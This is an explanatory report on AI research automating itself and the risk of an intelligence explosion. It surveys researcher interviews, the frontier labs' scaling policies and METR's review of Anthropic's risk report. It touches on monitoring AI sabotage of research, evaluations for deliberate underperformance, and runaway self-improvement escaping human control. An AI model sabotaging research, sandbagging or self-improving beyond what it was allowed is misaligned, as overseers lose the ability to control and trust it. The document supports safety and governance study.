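For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. However, Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improvement, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who take the subject seriously.

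Doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews and were much more common than outright dismissal. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to pick out the good ones. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical.

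People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. One researcher who had left a leading company attributed the confidence there to having watched earlier objections prove false, one after another. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and another participant said that raising the subject there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have incentives for their views, since companies need investors to believe in rapid progress and academics need reviewers to think them sensible. The company researchers had better information, though, because they were using systems that outsiders had not seen.

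A researcher at one of the companies expected self-improvement to be gradual and to look like an increase in the supply of labour. The researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" in which self-improvement doesn't exist until somebody gets it working one day. The gradual account describes 2026 fairly well so far. That is a reason to doubt that an accident would involve a program suddenly running away, but gradual automation is also how an accumulation accident would happen.

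Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, or limits that should trigger a major response from companies or governments. The researchers they asked disagreed about whether these would work. One forecaster pointed out that a precise limit, such as a test score, gradually stops reflecting the danger it is supposed to represent, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Another respondent noted that a broad ban on self-improvement could cover even a compiler. Almost everyone favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

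Hibbard's confidence that news would get out looks less justified given what researchers expect companies to do. Of the 20 researchers with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping the models private was that selling them would help competitors. Others thought companies would need the revenue too much to withhold them.

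### Sceptics who expect slow change for other reasons

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies still have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than restrict who can develop AI, since restrictions would concentrate power in a few organisations.

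The argument for slow progress fits hospitals and law firms better than AI laboratories. A laboratory can adopt its own tools as soon as they work, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a profession. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in little more than a year. The process of using AI to build better AI could speed up while the rest of the economy changed slowly, and most people would then see little sign of it.

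Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language models lack a basic requirement for human-level intelligence, a proper model of the physical world, and that making them larger won't get them there. He expects better designs to arrive gradually and wants their makers to build guardrails into the systems' objectives. Steven Byrnes, who imagined a "brain in a basement", also thinks nobody has found the decisive design yet, but he fears that progress will be very fast once someone does. Doubts about language models therefore don't by themselves imply a slow takeoff, and may just mean that the important component will come from someone whom fewer people are watching.

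In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra suggested that AI might master every test people devise and still do poorly outside them, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, expected the models' weakest abilities to hold them back. Models can write far more code than a person, but that does not make a researcher 100 times as productive. A new model amazes people, and after a month or so they notice where its judgement fails. Schulman thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect.

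Charlie O'Neill of Baseten wondered how much better a learning system could get than current methods allow. If those methods are already near the limit, even a million automated AI researchers couldn't find large improvements. Nobody knows where that limit is, so this is a reason for uncertainty more than for confidence in slow progress.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can sustain recursive self-improvement. For an intelligence explosion, the feedback would have to continue until AI used a fixed stock of chips and data many orders of magnitude more efficiently, and he sees too little evidence that it would. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took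 the other side, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Both thought the disagreement was smaller than it looks, because either number means the world needs a sensible plan. An engineer would consider a 20 percent chance of a bridge collapsing within three years a serious risk.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel had been one of the better-known people predicting slower progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he observed that companies were training models on one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that could learn as people do would not need this training. He argued that the approach was doomed if such a system was close, and that AGI was probably not close if the approach was necessary.

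By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he gives progress in mathematics as a main reason. Models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. They did this without showing much ability to ask deep new questions, a lack that had seemed a serious weakness.

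Patel thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new concept more than a long list of solved conjectures. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can find out by running an experiment. Patience and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas, which models already have, may be enough to find many such changes.

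He also cites figures from inside the laboratories. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The OpenAI figure measures spending, which can easily grow faster than what researchers learn from it.

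Patel still believes that models learn badly on the job and are worse than people at almost everything, but he no longer thinks AI has to overcome these weaknesses before it can speed up its own development. He expects narrow progress in AI research to bring general progress, because learning methods developed for one task tend to work on others. Like the transformer, reasoning models were first used for narrow tasks, such as school mathematics, and turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

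One critic replied that defining a good score is most of the work, and that AI will exploit a bad one. Patel answered that some good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A study he had paid for, covering training data from 2019 to 2026, found that data explained more of the progress than network design did. It also found that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial examples, which are jobs for AI researchers. If so, data may be less of a bottleneck than it appears, at least in the first stage of training. The critic still has a point about later stages, where companies have to turn vague goals into tasks that a computer can mark.

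### What each of them would do differently if wrong

If Goertzel was wrong, the early systems he wanted to study could themselves be dangerous. He would have needed to test them separately for skill at AI research, without waiting until they seemed generally intelligent, and to restrict self-modification from the start. Neither precaution would have been much of a burden for OpenCog.

If progress turned out to be fast, Hibbard would have needed a law in place before the machines were ready. He had drafted a regulation at the Singularity Institute's request, but he still lacked a way to trigger it that did not depend on the public being frightened first. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to accept the kind of limits on leading laboratories that they now think harmful, because resilience takes years to build. LeCun's problem would be that a different type of system, without his guardrails, had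 arrived first.

Karpathy's keeping autoresearch private would have made little difference, because the idea is simple enough that other programmers would soon have written their own versions.

Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. If he is wrong, the best time for one may pass before most people agree it is needed. He and Kokotajlo both want the United States to stop antagonising China if a treaty may eventually be necessary, and that would be useful on either timeline.

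People who expect fast progress can be wrong too. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If they do and he is wrong about the timing, useful AI will arrive later than it could have, and some people will die of diseases it would have cured. But the laboratories would at least have better security, which they need anyway.

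A developer who expects slow progress can also decide in advance what would count as evidence against it. Most of the people whom Field and colleagues interviewed could name such evidence. One named an AI that worked alone on 40-hour tasks, another an AI that trained a fair-sized language model with very little help, and a third an AI that invented a new training method and showed that it worked at scale. Writing down such a test takes little effort and makes the result harder to explain away when it comes. The test also has to leave enough time to act, because Patel's views shifted over about three months and few governments could pass a law that quickly.

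## Publishing components and setting limits on them

A developer can shut down a program that runs on the team's own computers, or add an improvements counter to it. Once the code is public, other people can remove the counter and combine the rest with parts the developer has never heard of, which is how an assembly accident would happen. The developer's best chance to prevent one is before publication, when it is hardest to know what others will build.

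### Reasons to withhold

Yudkowsky's institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, stopped publishing most of its work in 2018. Nate Soares, who ran it at the time, announced that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares worried that a better basic understanding of minds could help people build powerful AI as easily as safe AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to wonder, while developing an idea, whether it would be safe to publish.

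Two years later, MIRI reported that the research it had mostly kept private had made too little progress to remain its main effort. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading or only hid failed approaches that others could have avoided.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed something less drastic in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wanted researchers to check how much a safety method improves general ability, and to favour methods that improve safety more than they improve general ability. One of their examples of safety work that also makes AI more capable is training a model to be truthful. A model that was extremely good at finding the truth would be a general research assistant, and companies would probably use it to build better AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore preferred work on honesty, which means getting a model to report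 what it believes, whether or not it knows very much.

That check would catch a method that makes today's models smarter, but it would have missed the best-known example of an interpretability finding that helped someone design a new language model. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same thing will follow it again. Their paper explained part of how existing models work but didn't improve any of them.

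Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues published Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, a design based on state space models. These models read text in order and keep a running summary instead of comparing every word with every other. They need much less computation to process long texts, but they had been worse than transformers at language. To find out why, the team used small artificial tests of recall, one of which required a model to do what an induction head does. A transformer scored 100 percent on that test, and the better of two existing state space models scored 35.6 percent. The team then designed H3 to pass the tests, and it nearly matched a transformer of the same size at predicting real text. The following year, Dao and Albert Gu built on H3 in Mamba, a more successful design.

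The interpretability finding was a component here, used as part of a test suite. Designers learned from it what was missing, which the missing-part argument assumes nobody knows. But the finding doesn't deserve all the credit, since simple recall tests were several years older and the team might have diagnosed the problem with those. Withholding the paper would also have deprived other safety researchers of one of the clearer explanations of how language models learn from their prompts.

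A more direct case came in August 2026, when Anthropic released the harness, or scaffold, it had used to run AI agents as alignment researchers, so that others could build on it. The agents had worked on reducing failures such as deception in small models. A harness that lets agents propose, run and compare alignment experiments should need fairly little modification to do the same for experiments on a training method, because much of the machinery is the same, although the score is different.

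### Goertzel's answer, and a difficulty with it

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued for openness in "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (*Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2012). They thought nobody could guarantee that an advanced AI would be friendly, but that developers could improve the odds. Their suggestions included teaching an AI ethics in stages, as one would teach a child, and developing ethical theory alongside working systems so that each could inform the other. Open development suits this plan because outsiders can inspect the system, object to it and help correct it.

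Their ninth suggestion was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They argued that as computers got cheaper, people with little interest in ethics would find it easier to build AGI by brute force, so more careful people should start before that happened. Their fourth suggestion was that the early stages of recursive self-improvement should be slow and involve people closely.

An open-source project can follow the fourth suggestion on its own computers, but it can't make anyone else follow it. A company that downloads the code can run it a thousand times faster without anyone monitoring it. Openness helps when a flaw is visible in the code and the people who find it want to fix it, but it helps much less when the danger comes from a combination of components that exists only on someone else's machines.

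### When the most optimistic developer decides

If many people are able to release something, it becomes public as soon as one of them does. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises even if everyone involved is well-meaning and equally competent.

Suppose releasing a certain tool would do more harm than good, but developers can only estimate this, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. If one developer has the tool, the chance of a release is 16 percent. If five have it and judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 58 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. The risk rises even though each developer is as careful as before, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the tool is released.

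Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by taking a vote. In the example, if the errors follow a bell curve and the five developers release the tool only when their average estimate is favourable, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 58 percent to about 1 percent. A developer who can't consult the others can still treat their silence as evidence. If several capable teams have had the same tool for a year and none has published it, they may know of a reason not to.

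The unilateralist's curse is a less useful guide for simple tools. Thousands of programmers could have written something like autoresearch, many of them without knowing that there was anything to discuss, so no vote could have included them all. Consultation can prevent a release mainly when a few people who know each other hold a result that would be hard to rediscover. Even then, if any member of the group can block a release, the most pessimistic member decides, and useful work goes unpublished.

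### The workshop in Rio

Researchers argued about openness again in 2026, when the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, accepted a workshop on recursive self-improvement. The organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, a co-author of the 2025 interviews with AI researchers, told the magazine Foom that it was "completely wild and crazy that this is happening, it's unconscionable." He thought the field was treating the subject like an obscure mathematical problem.

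Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, admitted to Foom that the organisers could have made the emphasis on safety clearer. But Zhuge thought RSI was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. Zhuge also said research on RSI safety would be very welcome.

The announcements support part of Krueger's complaint. ICLR (2026) published an abstract that groups the contributions under five headings, such as what changes inside a system and what counts as evidence of improvement, but none is about safety. The workshop's own page on the ICLR event has six headings, including "alignment, security, and safety", but explains that one as long-term stability and the risk of regression. Those are concerns about a self-improving system getting worse, while Krueger was worried about what happens if it keeps getting better.

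On the other hand, the papers themselves look mostly like ordinary component research. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110, including a memory system for AI agents and a program that learns to make better-looking academic presentations. Keeping the presentation program secret would seem to benefit no one. The memory system is more like a part that somebody else might need, but a reviewer picking the dangerous papers out of the 110 would have had little to go on.

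Jeff Clune, one of the speakers, had helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine and co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade. He expects the technology to cure diseases and relieve poverty. He also considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he thinks people who care about safety should help build it. He points out that the same search methods can find a model's failures automatically.

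These reasons support doing the research but not publishing it. Inevitability is also a weak justification for any one person's choices. If a hundred researchers each do the work because they think someone else would anyway, it will get done sooner than if half of them had waited. Clune's point about finding failures is stronger, because defenders need tools for that before more capable models arrive.

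In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and propose instead building AI that is good at doing research with people. Both worked at Meta, one of the workshop's two sponsors. Keeping people involved in the research would make a sudden runaway less likely. It would do less about accumulation, since Weston and Foerster also want their approach to speed up AI research.

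### Limits based on measurement

Nobody can reliably identify a dangerous component, so the largest companies watch for its effects. Each has a written policy that describes how much AI research its models would have to automate before the company took further precautions. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May. The entries below for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow the September 2025 version.

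| Company and level | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and outside review if the public risk report omits important material |
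| OpenAI, High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
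| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

Anthropic's doubling is harder to reach than it sounds. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the research effort usually brings less than twice the progress.

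A fivefold speed-up could come too late as a warning. Suppose the multiplication factor k has been 0.5 for long enough that AI progress has settled at twice the speed it would have without feedback, and then k rises to 1.05, so that the loop sustains itself. Progress would reach about 3.1 times the no-feedback speed after one round, 4.3 after two and 5.5 after three. If each round takes six months, progress would pass the fivefold threshold in OpenAI's test a year and a half after k rose, and would then have to keep up that pace for several months to meet the test. Anthropic's test would already have been met before k rose, which makes it a better warning, but it could also be met when the loop is not sustaining itself.

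OpenAI's other test for the Critical level, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier notice. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that the framework has no criterion for "superhuman", although models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. The critique also points out that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement.

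The promised halt may also be short. OpenAI's framework calls for the same response to Critical ability in cybersecurity, and in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level. A company can end the halt by specifying safeguards that it considers adequate.

Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a model above its threshold, no competitor will have one soon, and it can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It doesn't promise to stop unconditionally, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That is a reasonable description of the problem, but the condition about competitors makes the limit weakest when several companies have similar capabilities, which is also when each has the most reason to automate its research.

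### How Anthropic judged its own model

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

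The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have had to give the same answer as one who thought it was one in a thousand. Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement.

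METR also objected to the survey's wording. Employees read that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and an answer option for a chance below 1 percent.

A larger gap in the argument was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction. This is the accumulation accident, and a survey about replacing a whole employee could miss it.

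METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. This record of use is good evidence about a model that is already public, but it can't help decide whether to switch on a new one. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it did not use that right and removed nothing.

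By August, Anthropic was saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Webull. It had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had a more powerful internal model that it did not intend to release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that this model scored 62.8 percent on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers, up from 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

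The policy's trigger is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Tests that no longer register improvements can't show whether Anthropic has reached it, so under the policy the company's management has to judge. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had already observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new system still depends largely on self-reporting.

### Better gauges

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that would make such judgements less dependent on opinion. Some come from experiments, such as telling an AI to sabotage a research project and counting how often the company's monitoring catches it. Others come from ordinary records of how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and how much of its research budget goes on computing instead of people.

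Each metric has an obvious weakness. Spending on computing rises when AI replaces researchers, but also when chips get more expensive. Benchmarks leave out vague goals and long projects. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to read the metrics together. If AI systems take part in more of the important decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-written work, people are probably losing control of the process, even if neither figure is alarming alone.

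The easiest thing to report first may be a list of what AI systems can do without human approval. A laboratory that lets agents start large training runs by themselves has changed its research loop, regardless of benchmark results. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. A total would hide which company was ahead, but it may be more informative than each company's figure when the research loop runs through several companies.

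All fourteen describe laboratories or models, not components. A company could fill part of that gap by recording what produced its largest gains, including any published tools and methods. After a few years, these records would show whether outside components matter as much as the argument about accidents requires.

### Whom the rules reach

The company policies are voluntary and bind only the companies that wrote them, so a programmer who publishes a scaffold has no duties under them, even if Anthropic later adopts it. If Anthropic does, the scaffold's effect should eventually appear in its measurements.

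State laws have about the same limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at large developers of frontier models.

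A component can fall far below these limits. A modern graphics chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Karpathy's two-day Autoresearch run on one chip used less than 2 × 10²⁰ operations, about half a million times below the compute limit. The company that makes AIDE² rents its models from others and trains no frontier model of its own. A professor who publishes a new training method may run nothing larger than a laboratory experiment, and someone who writes a test suite doesn't need to train a model at all.

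A small firm that modifies a very large open model might qualify as a frontier developer in California, because the state counts the computing used for the original training as well as for the changes. However, the firm's low revenue would exempt it from most of the obligations.

Large companies can also publish components freely, because the laws cover dangerous models and serious incidents, not research papers. If Google invented a successor to the transformer, neither statute would obviously require it to consult anyone before publishing the design.

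The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to share technical information with whoever builds the system. In what was evidently a deliberate choice, legislators exempted suppliers who release their tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is itself a general-purpose model.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is trying to define thresholds for systems that can modify their own behaviour. These thresholds could in principle cover a self-editing agent from a two-person company. The institute acknowledges there is "no consensus on what that should look like".

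### The price of going further

A rule covering components would mostly catch harmless ones. Suppose developers publish 10,000 relevant tools a year, one of which would help start a runaway loop. Suppose also that a regulator has a test that detects 90 percent of dangerous tools and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The regulator would investigate about 500 harmless tools a year and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the dangerous one. These figures are invented, and they are generous because no such test exists.

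Small developers would bear much of the cost. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that small and medium-sized firms may lack the money and expertise to comply with AI rules, and suggests that governments subsidise their safety testing. CSET wants to protect these firms because what they learn by building on models could lead to advances in the next generation of models. Anyone worried about accumulation would see this same process as the danger. A government that wants both to win a technological race and to slow the research loop will have to decide whether the benefit or the danger matters more to it.

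Anthropic's policy also recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and that these bodies try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That exemption makes sense for a firm whose product can do little harm by itself, but nearly every component also fits that description.

Limits on components would also hinder safety research. A rule on test suites would apply to METR's tasks, which AI companies could use as training targets, and a rule on scaffolds would apply to Anthropic's alignment harness. In the United States, a licensing scheme for AI code would probably also have to survive a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court held in 2000, in a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code.

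Placing the duty on the companies that adopt components would avoid most of these problems. These companies are few, already have safety staff, and can measure what a new tool does to their research. A law could require them to test an outside component on a small scale before giving it to thousands of agents, and to report an unexpected jump. These requirements would come too late for a component that nobody should have published. They also would not reach a hidden project, or a maker of open models in a country without such a law.

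A developer who is unsure about a release can do something similar without any law. The developer can show it privately to a few people who know the field, including at least one who is more worried than the developer, and ask what they would combine it with. For a typical library, this would take an afternoon.
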